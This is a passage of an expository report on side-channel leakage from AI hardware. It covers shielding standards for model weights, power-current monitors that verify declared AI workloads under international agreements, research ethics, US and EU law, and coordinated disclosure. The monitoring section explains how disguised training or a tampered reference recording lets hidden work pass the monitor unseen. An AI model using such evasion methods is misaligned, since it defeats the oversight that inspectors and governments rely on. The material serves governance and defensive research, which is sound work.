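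The draft borrows from the US rules for rooms in which officials handle highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a complete enclosure with radio shielding and normally no windows. Dedicated equipment conditions the power supply to prevent information leaking through the power line, and wireless devices are banned. The racks that process the most valuable models get their own shielding. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how strong this rack shielding must be, or whether the most sensitive systems need a separate rack, room or building.

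They also want hardware that limits how much data can leave the area where the weights are. If copying a model with a trillion 8-bit weights must take at least ten years, the limit is about 25,000 bits per second. That allows roughly 800 tokens of plain text per second, which might be enough for a small research group but not for a popular chatbot. Such a limit can be highly effective in one setting and unworkable in another, which helps to explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about the measure.

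*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), draft SP 800-239 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only the computing environment and leaves the building and its power and cooling to a separate project. It mentions side channels as a danger when customers share machines, in virtual environments, and in the small processors that administrators use to control servers remotely. It doesn't address radio emissions.

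| Document | Attackers | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, level 4 | Leading state groups in routine operations | Protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks |
| RAND, level 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Added noise, time delays, constant inference time |
| Thiergart and colleagues | The same as RAND's level 5 | Shielded rooms and racks, conditioned power, no wireless devices |
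| Guo and Tomlinson | Criminals, industrial spies, insiders and states | No measures, because buildings are outside the draft's scope |

RAND's level 5 mostly calls for changing what the machines emit, while the SL5 draft mostly calls for containing those emissions. This is partly because the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as construction, and a company can add noise or delays later.

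In a NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing and describe it as keeping data isolated even from the operator of the data centre. The draft was published nine months after TEE.fail showed how an operator can get around that isolation. NIST accepted comments until late September 2026, so a final version could still correct that description.

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible with the technology of the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a company could now build a level 5 facility for running finished models, using proven technology. The design relies on strict separation between systems and on data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The facility would have limited connections, fixed software and very few visitors. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects rather than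 general use.

### Gaps in the usual standards

Most data centres follow general security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used ones, including ISO/IEC 27001 and several from NIST, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It found that, outside classified settings, the standards rarely recommend enough protection against emissions.

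The wording of NIST's main catalogue of security measures, SP 800-53, helps to explain this. One measure tells organisations to follow national policies on emissions "based on the security category or classification of the information". An AI company's weights may be worth billions of dollars, but they usually aren't classified, so the company can easily conclude that the measure doesn't apply. The SL5 draft closes this gap by treating the most valuable models and secrets as if they were classified. However, companies would certify their own buildings, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge may provide less assurance than a government inspection.

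The Foundation for American Innovation also found no suitable rules for checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Shielding one room to contain emissions achieves little if a copy is stored in another, unshielded room. Instead of starting from scratch, the foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to SP 800-53, which is the approach the SL5 draft takes.

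A standard also has to be based on measurements, which are scarce for the largest AI chips. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and that independent researchers find it difficult to study because the designs are secret. IAPS wants governments to fund research on hardening the chips and to introduce a standard in stages, starting with current good practice. That order makes sense, because nobody can say how much shielding a data centre needs without knowing how strong its GPUs' emissions are.

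### Edge devices, rented servers and frontier laboratories

The maker of a camera, car or medical device has to rely on the chip and the model. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that these devices often have little protection against tampering and a tight budget. The cheapest precaution is to keep the most valuable model on a server and put a simpler one in the device. If the architecture is public anyway, the maker needs to protect only the weights. Training several versions of the vulnerable layers is possible on existing Edge TPUs, and a doorbell that analyses one image a second can probably tolerate running three times slower, though a car often can't. For future products, the maker can look for chips with built-in masking. Each device should also have its own encryption key, so that a thief who extracts one can't use it on the others.

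A company that rents a server cannot change the chip or the building. Its main options are to avoid sharing the machine with other tenants, use confidential computing, and pad the traffic it sends to its customers. It can also ask the provider who can get near the racks and whether anyone checks the racks for added devices. Shielding is rarely worth demanding for a single rented GPU in a guarded data centre.

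A frontier laboratory with its own buildings has the widest choice of defences. Guards, device bans and limits on outgoing data should come before shielding, because they also stop much easier kinds of theft. Shielding becomes important when the laboratory expects a state to place a transmitter inside or a receiver nearby. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add the necessary construction at short notice, while MIRI thinks that sheet-metal enclosures could go around existing racks quickly. MIRI's goal is less strict, since it accepts a leak of a few kilobits per second, which is slow enough to protect the weights of a large model but not its encryption keys or architecture. Protecting those from a hidden transmitter would require the stricter shielding, and the laboratory would still have to vet the employees who know the architecture by heart.

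## When inspectors measure AI hardware: verification and confidentiality

Some researchers want inspectors to measure the same signals that companies try to hide from spies. Governments might one day agree to limit large AI training runs, and each would want evidence that the others were keeping to the agreement. A sensor on a power cable could help provide that evidence, but the inspector could also use it to learn things that a company has good reason to keep secret.

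### Checking a declaration from outside

In the usual proposal, the operator of a data centre declares what its chips are doing, such as answering customers' requests with a particular model, and an inspector checks that they do nothing else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe two kinds of outside device for this, taps on communication lines and sensors for signals such as power and electromagnetic emissions. They aim to detect violations that use thousands of advanced chips for months, because smaller ones could fall within the margin of error.

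An inspector can't rely on the GPU's own power readings, because the operator's software could replay old ones. The inspector could instead add their own external sensor to existing machines.

Taps would provide the strongest evidence. The traffic between racks includes a model's intermediate results, and MIRI thinks this traffic could be used to prove that a data centre runs only approved models. But someone, or some trusted program, would have to examine it. Measuring a power cable exposes less, because the cable carries no readable prompts or weights, though it also provides weaker evidence.

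Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how little total energy use proves. In simplified form, a machine's energy use is

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

where C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ is the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ are the energy each kind takes, and E₀ covers everything else, such as cooling. The meter shows only E. Suppose 100 declared operations can honestly take between 1 and 1.5 joules each. Leaving E₀ aside, a reading of 150 joules fits 100 expensive operations, but it also fits 100 cheap ones plus 50 hidden ones at 1 joule each.

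Using measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs, the team found that in the worst case an inspector with a meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because capacity is defined for the declared number format, and the chip is faster in some others. The limit fell to 5.9 per cent under the strictest conditions, which include letting the inspector re-run the declared work. But that requires access to the model and its data, which companies most want to protect.

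### A detector that knows only permitted work

The pattern of the current over time contains more information than the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests recording the "signatures" of permitted work on the operator's own chips and later flagging anything that doesn't match, so an inspector wouldn't need examples of every possible violation.

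Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. A probe around its power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings per second. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle.

The detector divides the recording into five-second windows and reduces each to 25 numbers that describe the rhythm and frequencies of the current. It is built from windows of declared work, without any examples of training. It splits these windows into ever smaller groups along randomly chosen dividing lines, and repeats this 500 times. A window unlike the others tends to end up alone after a few splits, which gives it a high score. The alarm threshold is set so that 95 per cent of windows in a second recording of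 declared work score below it.

The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. The shortest episodes lasted about five seconds. In 8.8 hours of declared work, it raised one alarm.

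The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours. The detector raised no alarms during the 28 minutes of text generation, but such a short test can't rule out as many as six false alarms an hour. The test day included no prompt reading. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Inspectors would need a way to combine alarms from many chips, which Kimpson didn't test.

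An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. Ordinary calculations unrelated to AI kept the alarm on 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

### An honest reference

The two recordings of declared work are the detector's reference. It learns what permitted work looks like from the first, and the second is used to set its threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when either recording is wrong.

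| Reference | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation only, in both recordings | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | On for 99.97 per cent of idle time |
| Text generation only in the first, idle time added to the second | All 188 episodes missed | None |
| Training mixed into the second | Best-disguised run missed completely | Fewer than with a complete reference |

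An inspector would soon notice the constant alarms in the second case. The last two failures are more dangerous because the monitor raises no alarms and seems to work. Unfamiliar work in the second recording gets high scores, which raise the threshold until the scores for real training fall below it. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to a recording of about 28 minutes was enough to cause this.

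Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with work that it ought to flag. Testing it only with ordinary training isn't sufficient, because the monitor still flagged over 99.66 per cent of ordinary training when it could no longer detect the best-disguised run. The reference should also span several days. In a rougher check, a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of text generation from other days.

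Above all, someone has to make sure the operator runs only declared work during the recording. In Scher and Thiergart's version, an inspector gets temporary access to the code at the start and again whenever the work changes significantly. The company may therefore reveal more while setting up the sensor than the sensor records. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge the privacy and security risks of this access, and suggest a neutral inspector who lives on site and has limited contact with home.

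### What else the recording reveals

The best-supported risk is that measurements reveal a company's business activity. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took five-second recordings of one type of GPU running 17 public language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. Training stands out because the current usually drops briefly whenever the model updates its weights. A continuous recording could therefore show when a company starts a training run, how long each step takes and when the run stops. A competitor could use this to anticipate a new model or notice that a run had failed.

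Power readings also contain some information about the type of model. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a detector that was trained only on readings from the training of Llama models. It classified the training of Qwen, another family of language models, as similar, and the training of an image-recognition network as less similar. These readings came from the GPU itself, but an outside probe measures much the same thing.

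An inspector might also be able to recover a model's architecture, but this is an inference from other experiments, since neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp tried it. The closest evidence is Maia and Xiao's attack, which also used a sensor at the GPU's power cable. Kimpson's sampling was probably fast enough for a similar attack, since a layer that runs for one millisecond would produce 200 readings. But Maia and Xiao used a different sensor, different GPUs and mostly image-recognition networks. ModelSpy's results are less relevant because they came from radio emissions. In a real data centre, an inspector might have only one sensor for a whole rack, so the signals of several GPUs would overlap.

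Researchers could begin to settle the question by testing whether a program can use Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings to determine the number and width of the layers in models it hasn't seen. If it can, companies would have a much stronger case against detailed recordings.

### One signal for attack and maintenance

The same conflict arises on reconfigurable chips (FPGAs). In *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, Meyers (2026) built voltage sensors from the chip's own circuits. When the voltage drops, signals travel more slowly through these circuits, so the delay shows how hard the rest of the chip is working.

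In a thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Meyers first uses these sensors for attacks. The attacks reconstructed images and sounds from a single trace well enough that a classifier recognised up to 96 per cent of them. They also revealed how the chip reuses its circuits for several units of a layer in turn. Knowing this raised the accuracy of counting the units from 44 to 100 per cent.

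The same sensors identified which model a chip was running, with no errors across the models, devices and temperatures tested. A customer could use this to check that a cloud provider is running the right model. Another detector used the voltage to find hardware faults. At 30 to 60 images per second, it found them in less than a second in most of the cases tested, and its logic occupied about 0.1 per cent of the chip, not counting the sensors. Meyers also used voltage patterns to recognise inputs unlike anything in the model's training data.

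A chip's owner can't tell from the hardware whether a sensor is there for maintenance or spying. That depends on the program that analyses the readings and on who receives the results. Meyers's fault detector analyses the readings on the chip and outputs a simple warning. An inspection sensor could work in a similar way, but two parties who distrust each other would both have to trust its results, which wasn't a requirement for the fault detector.

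### Giving the inspector less

Researchers have measured in detail how coarser sampling affects detection, but have not done so for other ways of reducing exposure. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate from 9.8 million to 38,000 readings per second, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent. Their tests didn't include disguised training, which is harder to detect. In Rahman and Tajdari (2026), *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a classifier that used the GPU's own much slower readings was 98.2 per cent accurate overall but detected only 43 per cent of the hardest disguised cases.

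Nobody has measured how much confidentiality a company gains from coarser sampling. At 38,000 readings per second, a layer that runs for one millisecond still produces 38 readings. Nearly all of the useful signal lies below 20,000 hertz, which helps the inspector but also means that sampling at this rate removes little of it. Chaudhuri and colleagues could tell known families of language models apart with only a few readings per second. Measuring only a whole building's total power would hide much more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, presents a detector for such measurements, but they have tested it only on simulated data.

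Processing the signal inside a sealed device looks more promising. Kimpson's detector turns about a million readings into 25 numbers every five seconds, so the device could keep those numbers and discard the readings. Both the inspector and the company would then have to trust the device, and the inspector couldn't check the original signal after a disputed alarm. Kimpson has shown that the 25 numbers are enough for detection, but nobody has tested such a device in an inspection or measured what those numbers reveal about a model.

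The device could also report only pass or fail. A result every five seconds adds up to 17,280 a day and shows exactly when something unusual happened, while a daily result reveals very little. But the inspector can't tell a software update from a violation from a pass-or-fail result alone, and would have to ask for more data or visit the site after every false alarm. A faulty reference could also make the device report a pass every time. This option hasn't been tested between parties who distrust each other.

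Deleting recordings limits what a thief or a dishonest inspector can take later. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping stored training data and prompts for perhaps only days, especially if the inspector finds no discrepancies. The same rule could apply to recordings of electrical current, but inspectors then couldn't recheck old recordings with a better detector, or after discovering that the reference was wrong. None of these studies tested how much deletion would weaken detection, or how a company could confirm that no copy remained.

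All these measures depend on equipment that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides have examined. The company would scan the devices, take a random sample apart and limit what they can transmit. Inspectors would read them on site under the company's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. This would take years to develop, and one sensor for every chip could require millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper and reveal less about individual chips, but it would make hiding work easier. The general approach has precedents in arms control, but nobody has yet built and tested such a system for AI.

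In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on communication lines that record only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. An inspector could later demand the data behind a particular hash, and a protected facility would check it. This reduces routine exposure, but the company has to keep the data, and the inspector sees nothing until someone asks for it. The researchers haven't built a demonstration device yet, but they expect one to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

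### What each side can reasonably ask

Advocates of verification argue that states won't limit their AI development unless they can check on their rivals. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) supports monitoring computing power because large data centres are easier to observe than data or algorithms. Many advocates also regard confidentiality as part of the design. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the choice between verifiability and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy", because protected hardware could process sensitive data without showing it to the inspector. TEE.fail weakens this argument by showing that attestations can be forged.

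Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, a sensor could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They also note that arms-control inspections have had to avoid leaking trade secrets, although protecting security secrets mattered more. The communication taps are a particular concern because, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* acknowledges, the evidence they capture contains business secrets and customer data. The inspector therefore wouldn't receive that evidence directly.

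Present evidence suggests that a company risks more by giving inspectors its code, or letting them re-run its work, than by allowing a current probe. The company can still reasonably refuse to hand over continuous raw recordings, because Kimpson's detector doesn't need them once it has calculated its 25 numbers. The inspector can insist on witnessing the reference recording and on testing the monitor without warning. A trial with a willing company could show whether both sides can accept those terms, and how many false alarms occur in a real data centre.

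## Running a study without exposing anyone's data

Inspectors would measure AI hardware under an agreement with its operator, but researchers measuring the same signals have to arrange permission themselves. The safety of a study depends mostly on what they decide before the first recording. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) warns that security research can itself expose sensitive information, disrupt services or help attackers. Side-channel studies carry all three risks, because the recordings may contain a stranger's data, the measuring program may slow down other people's work, and a successful experiment is also a working attack.

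### Does the question need an attack?

Many questions about leaks can be answered without exposing anyone's data. To find out whether a metal enclosure weakens a GPU's emissions, a company can compare the signal inside and outside the enclosure without recovering any data from the signal. Existing recordings, such as those Gargiulo and Kulp published, can answer other questions. Sometimes the provider's documentation is enough, for example to find out whether customers share a cache.

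Researchers are justified in running an attack when they need to find out what an observer can learn, because a leak test can't answer that question. Even then, they can usually stop early. If they recover one sentence they wrote themselves, they have shown that prompts can leak. Recovering a hundred customers' prompts would add little evidence and do far more harm.

### Whose hardware and whose model?

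Four designs are available, in order of increasing risk to other people:

| Design | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether an attack fails even with ideal measurements | Whether real hardware leaks in the way the simulation assumes |
| Open model on the researchers' own device | Whether a particular chip and program leak, and how much | Whether a commercial service leaks too |
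| Vendor's test system, under an agreement | Whether hardware that outsiders can't buy or inspect leaks | Whether customers' systems behave the same way |
| Live service, with written consent | Whether a leak survives real traffic and existing defences | Whether other services leak, or the same one after an update |

Simulating an attack exposes nobody's data, and a simulation's negative results are more reliable than its positive ones. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* used simulation to show that some attacks fail even without noise. An attack that succeeds in simulation still needs to be tested on a real chip, because the leakage model may be wrong.

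Openly available models are the best choice for most physical measurements, because researchers can compare each recovered weight with the true one, and a trace would reveal no company's secrets if it were stolen. They should choose the inputs just as carefully. For example, a team testing a smart camera should show it pictures from a public data set instead of pointing it at a street. Second-hand devices may still hold the previous owner's data. Antennas also pick up signals from nearby computers, so researchers should make radio measurements in a shielded room. The main limitation is scale, because measurements of one consumer GPU reveal little about a model that runs on dozens of GPUs and serves many customers.

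A vendor can provide hardware that isn't on sale and the true values to check the results against. The agreement should specify the systems, the dates, the permitted measurements and who keeps the traces. It should also say whether the vendor can block publication, because favourable results mean little if the vendor could have suppressed unfavourable ones. The vendor may have configured the test system more carefully than its customers configure theirs.

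Live services come last because other people's data passes through them. USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, asks researchers in its 2026 ethics guidelines to consider the costs to the provider and the risks to other users. The guidelines also tell them to look for alternatives, even difficult ones, and to keep the experiment small. Researchers can't justify an experiment only by pointing out that someone else has done something similar.

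Consent should come from someone with the authority to give it, and it should describe the planned measurements, since a general permission for "security testing" may not cover them. A provider's consent doesn't automatically cover its customers. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), the best-known ethics guide for security research, accepts that a provider may sometimes consent on its customers' behalf if asking each of them is impractical. This depends partly on what the customers have agreed to. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by using only their own accounts and invented prompts.

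### Owning both accounts

A study of leaks between cloud customers needs one account that observes and another that is observed. The researchers should control both, so that any secrets they recover are their own. They also need to know what the observed account was doing at each moment so they can check their guesses. Spying on a stranger would therefore make the experiment less reliable as well as unethical. In several of the prompt-cache studies, the researchers controlled both accounts.

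Researchers who control both the attacker's and the victim's accounts can still record strangers' activity if other customers are using the same machine. Anyone's activity can delay a program that times its own memory reads, and the recording doesn't show whose activity caused the delay. The safest solution is to rent the whole server and run two virtual machines on it, one as the attacker and one as the victim. This setup doesn't test how easily an attacker could get onto a particular victim's server. With the provider's permission, researchers can study that separately by checking how often two of their own accounts end up on the same machine.

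If the research team can't rent the whole server, it should ask the provider to keep other customers off it during the test. The team can then check that the server is clear by making a short, coarse recording while the observed account is idle. If the recording shows activity that neither the team nor the provider can explain, another customer may be using the server, and the team should stop.

### Traces are sensitive data

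A trace may contain information that its owner can't see by inspecting it. Horváth and colleagues recorded the emissions of an FPGA while it ran a model that classified handwritten digits. They couldn't tell the digits apart by simple inspection of the traces. They then trained a neural network on 90 per cent of the traces, and it correctly identified the digit in 88.6 per cent of the rest, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. The network needed no information about the model's architecture or weights.

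This was an easy test, with only ten possible answers and plenty of labelled examples from the same device. But it shows that researchers can't treat a trace as harmless just because they find nothing in it. Later methods may extract more from it, and fixing the leaky product won't change a recording that already exists.

The best protection is to record less. A study that needs 1,000 five-second recordings needs about 83 minutes in total, so there is no reason to leave the recorder running overnight. Researchers who study packet sizes and timing can immediately discard the packets' contents and the addresses of other devices. They should also use the lowest sampling rate that answers the question.

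Only the people who analyse the traces should have access to them, and the stored files should be encrypted. Keeping the labels separate from the traces also helps. The labels show what input produced each trace, so a thief who gets both could train a classifier like the one for the digits.

Researchers should set a deletion date for every data set at the start of the study. *The Menlo Report* recommends destroying risky data after the project, once others have had a reasonable time to check the results. Any data the researchers keep needs the same protection as before. These precautions matter most for recordings from live services. Researchers can often keep traces of a public model processing invented inputs much longer.

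If a stranger's data turns up anyway, the team should stop recording and shouldn't analyse the data to find out whose it is. The provider is usually better placed to identify the person. *The Menlo Report* suggests making a list, before the study begins, of people to notify. The team should secure the files and get agreement from the provider and the university's ethics board before deleting them, because the provider may first need to find out what was exposed. USENIX expects researchers to report unforeseen harm and what they did about it, but considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then explain in the paper how others could avoid it.

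### The Menlo Report and a rented server

*The Menlo Report*, written with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report on medical and behavioural research. It says researchers should consider whether a study could harm anyone, including people who aren't its subjects. This matters for side-channel research because an experiment on a chip may have no human subjects and still expose someone's prompts.

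Suppose a university team plans to rent a server with eight GPUs for a week to test whether a program on one GPU can detect when a language model on another is generating text. The method in *The Menlo Report* starts with a list of everyone the study could affect. Here that includes the server's provider and its other customers, the GPU's manufacturer, companies that rent similar servers, and the researchers themselves. The list should also include criminals who might use the results, so that the team can plan to make misuse harder.

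**Respect for persons** means that people take part voluntarily and that the study respects anyone else it affects. The team can't ask the provider's other customers for consent because it doesn't know who they are. It therefore rents all eight GPUs, though it needs only two, and writes its own prompts.

**Beneficence** means avoiding harm where possible and weighing any remaining harm against the benefits. Only benefits to society count, so the researchers can't include what a publication does for their careers. In this project the main benefit is that companies would learn whether renting a single GPU is safe. Constant memory reads could trigger the provider's alarms and waste its engineers' time, so the team announces the test dates and gives the provider a number to call.

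**Justice** concerns who bears the burdens of a study and who benefits. The team should choose a provider because its servers suit the research question, not because it is small and unlikely to object. If several providers use the same hardware, the team should say so in the paper, or the provider that cooperated will look uniquely unsafe.

**Respect for law and public interest** requires the team to check the relevant laws and contracts, including the provider's acceptable-use policy, and to be open about its methods. If the policy forbids security tests, the team needs a written exception. The team also keeps a record of its decisions so that others can examine them.

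The project is easy to defend in this form. If the team rented only two of the eight GPUs, strangers might be using the other six, and the same measurements could record their activity. The researchers would then be saving money by putting people who knew nothing about the study at risk.

An ethics board may not notice this difference. *The Menlo Report* warns that boards often lack the technical knowledge to recognise risky computer data and may exempt a study from review by mistake. Researchers therefore have to explain the risk to the board, and can't take an exemption as proof that the study carries no risk.

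### What the conferences require

Security researchers publish mainly at conferences, whose rules strongly influence how they work. Those rules change from year to year, and the calls for papers for 2027 differ noticeably:

| Conference | Ethics statement | Review |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged, no longer mandatory | Reviewers assess every paper's ethics |
| NDSS Symposium 2027 | Optional | An ethics board checks papers that reviewers flag |
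| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Mandatory at registration and in accepted papers | An ethics committee checks papers that reviewers flag |

For 2026, USENIX required an appendix that named everyone the research might affect, described the harms and explained the decisions to conduct and publish the study. For 2027, it still refers authors to the 2026 guidelines and may reject papers on ethical grounds, but it expects established methods to need only a short analysis. Measuring an open model on the team's own GPU would probably need only the short analysis, while testing a live service would need a fuller one.

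The NDSS Symposium can reject a paper over ethics regardless of its scientific merit, and warns that an exemption from a university's ethics board may not be enough. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has the most specific rules on studying other people's live systems. Authors must explain how they limited harm, and harm includes seeing confidential information and wasting the operator's staff time.

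All three conferences can reject a paper, but only after the experiment is over. Researchers should therefore write the ethics statement before they start measuring. If they can't write a convincing one, they still have time to change the design or drop the study, which USENIX notes is sometimes the right choice.

### Computer-misuse law

The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access a user is allowed. This is rarely a problem when researchers measure a device they own, but it can be when they measure someone else's server.

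Under the Department of Justice's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act policy, last updated in May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline to charge people for good-faith security research. The researcher must act solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and do so in a way designed to avoid harm. The results must be used mainly to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

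The policy also rules out charges of exceeding authorised access based only on breaking a public website's terms of service. However, prosecutors may charge someone who enters another person's account on a shared computer when they are allowed to use only their own. A side-channel observer stays in their own account and uses delays there to infer what happens in the other. The policy doesn't address this case, which is another reason for researchers to control both accounts. If the provider unambiguously tells the researchers to stop, the department will treat any further access as unauthorised.

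This protection is limited because the policy guides federal prosecutors but gives researchers no right they could enforce in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy doesn't affect civil claims under the same law, so a company can still sue. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or authorities in other countries. Recording other people's network traffic may separately violate wiretapping and privacy laws.

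### Copy protection

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Simply recording a chip's power consumption doesn't bypass a lock, but breaking the encryption on a camera's firmware to learn how the camera runs a model may.

The Library of Congress (2024) adopted the current exemptions from this rule in October 2024. One covers good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, or on other computers with the owner's or operator's permission. This exemption doesn't protect researchers from claims under other laws.

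The exemptions last three years. In October 2026, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office announced that she intends to recommend renewing all but one, which covers medical device repair, according to the office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists security research among the exemptions up for renewal, so that exemption will probably continue until October 2030, although the Librarian of Congress still has to approve the renewal.

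Research on an AI model's behaviour has less protection. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused a separate exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official who said the office was not judging the research itself, which it considered outside the scope of section 1201. The security exemption may not cover everything researchers do if they study both a device's leaks and its model's behaviour.

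### Trade secrets and contracts

A company's model weights and unpublished architecture can be trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits acquiring them by improper means, which include "espionage through electronic or other means". Reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by examining it) is not in itself improper. Someone who buys a camera and measures its chip therefore has a much better defence than someone who points an antenna at a company's office.

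Staying off a company's premises may not protect researchers from a trade-secret claim. In 1970, in *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Christopher*, a US appeals court ruled that photographing a half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane could be an improper way to obtain a trade secret, even though the photographers hadn't trespassed. The case applied Texas law and didn't involve radio emissions, but a company could make a similar argument about an antenna in the corridor.

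The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows people to observe, study, take apart and test a product that is publicly available, or one they lawfully possess if they have no valid duty to limit what they learn from it. A researcher who owns a device is in a fairly strong position, but one who rents a server has less certainty because the provider keeps the hardware and the rental contract may restrict testing.

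Many contracts forbid reverse engineering. US courts have enforced such terms, as in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), so an act that trade-secret law allows can still breach a contract. EU law gives lawful users of a program the right to observe and test how it works while running it normally, and a contract can't take that right away. The conditions for taking the program's code apart, as the BarraCUDA team did with Nvidia's software, are much stricter. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as a program under these rules.

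These uncertainties are greatest for shared servers and live services. Written permission from the provider removes many of them, but the provider can't waive the rights of a customer or of another company whose model runs there. Researchers should have a lawyer read the contracts before they begin. A student may not be able to afford a lawsuit that a university could. USENIX also wants teams to protect their junior members, who should be free to decline work that puts them at risk.

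### Reporting what the attacker needed

A paper should state exactly what access and knowledge the attack requires. In its 2026 rules, USENIX asks machine learning researchers to state who the attacker is, which part of the system the attacker targets, and how general and practical the attack is. Horváth and colleagues provide a useful checklist for physical attacks. It separates general conditions, such as being near the device, from the prior knowledge needed for a particular goal, such as knowing the inputs, the architecture or the hardware design.

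Small assumptions matter as well. Most of the architecture attacks in that survey assume that convolutional filters are square. On an image 224 pixels wide and high, a filter that is one pixel high and four wide needs

4 × 224 × 221 = 198,016 multiplications

and a two-by-two filter needs

4 × 223 × 223 = 198,916 multiplications,

a difference of less than half a per cent. When Horváth and colleagues recorded both, the traces looked almost the same apart from a slight difference in timing. An attack that considers only square filters would mistake the first for the second. Its reported accuracy wouldn't reveal this if the test models also had only square filters.

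Researchers should report failed attacks too, as Song and colleagues did for the set-ups in which their attack did no better than chance. A company deciding whether to pay for a separate server needs those results as much as the successes. Researchers should also say how many set-ups they tried before one worked, because the best of 20 attempts can look impressive by luck.

Researchers testing weight recovery should use trained models and make the attack rely on its own earlier guesses. If they instead supply the correct values at each step, they should say so next to the result.

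Researchers should claim no more than the number of weights they recovered supports. According to Horváth and colleagues, most weight-recovery studies demonstrated their method on a single filter with nine weights, which would be less than one in a million of the weights in ResNet-18. If an attack recovered nine first-layer weights from a known architecture, researchers should report exactly that, since calling it stealing a model would be misleading. Researchers who claim to have made a working copy should measure its accuracy and compare it with what a thief could achieve by starting from a free public model.

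## Disclosing and publishing a finding

Researchers who find a leak usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the affected vendors privately and agree with them on when to publish. If they published at once, attackers would learn about the leak on the same day as the companies that could fix it. If they told only the vendor and never published, customers couldn't protect themselves and the vendor would have little reason to hurry.

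### Whom to tell

A leak in an AI system often involves several companies. Suppose a program on one rented GPU can use delays to estimate the length of a chatbot's answers on another GPU in the same server. The delays arise in the hardware, but the cloud provider put both customers in one server, a software library determines how the chatbot uses memory, and the model's developer promised its users privacy.

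| Party | What it can change | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Firmware, advice to customers, future chips | Which chips leak, and with which settings |
| Cloud provider | Who shares a server, default settings | Whether one customer can observe another |
| Library maintainers | How programs use memory | Which operation causes the signal |
| Model developer | Padding, delays, choice of servers | What an observer learns about the users or the model |

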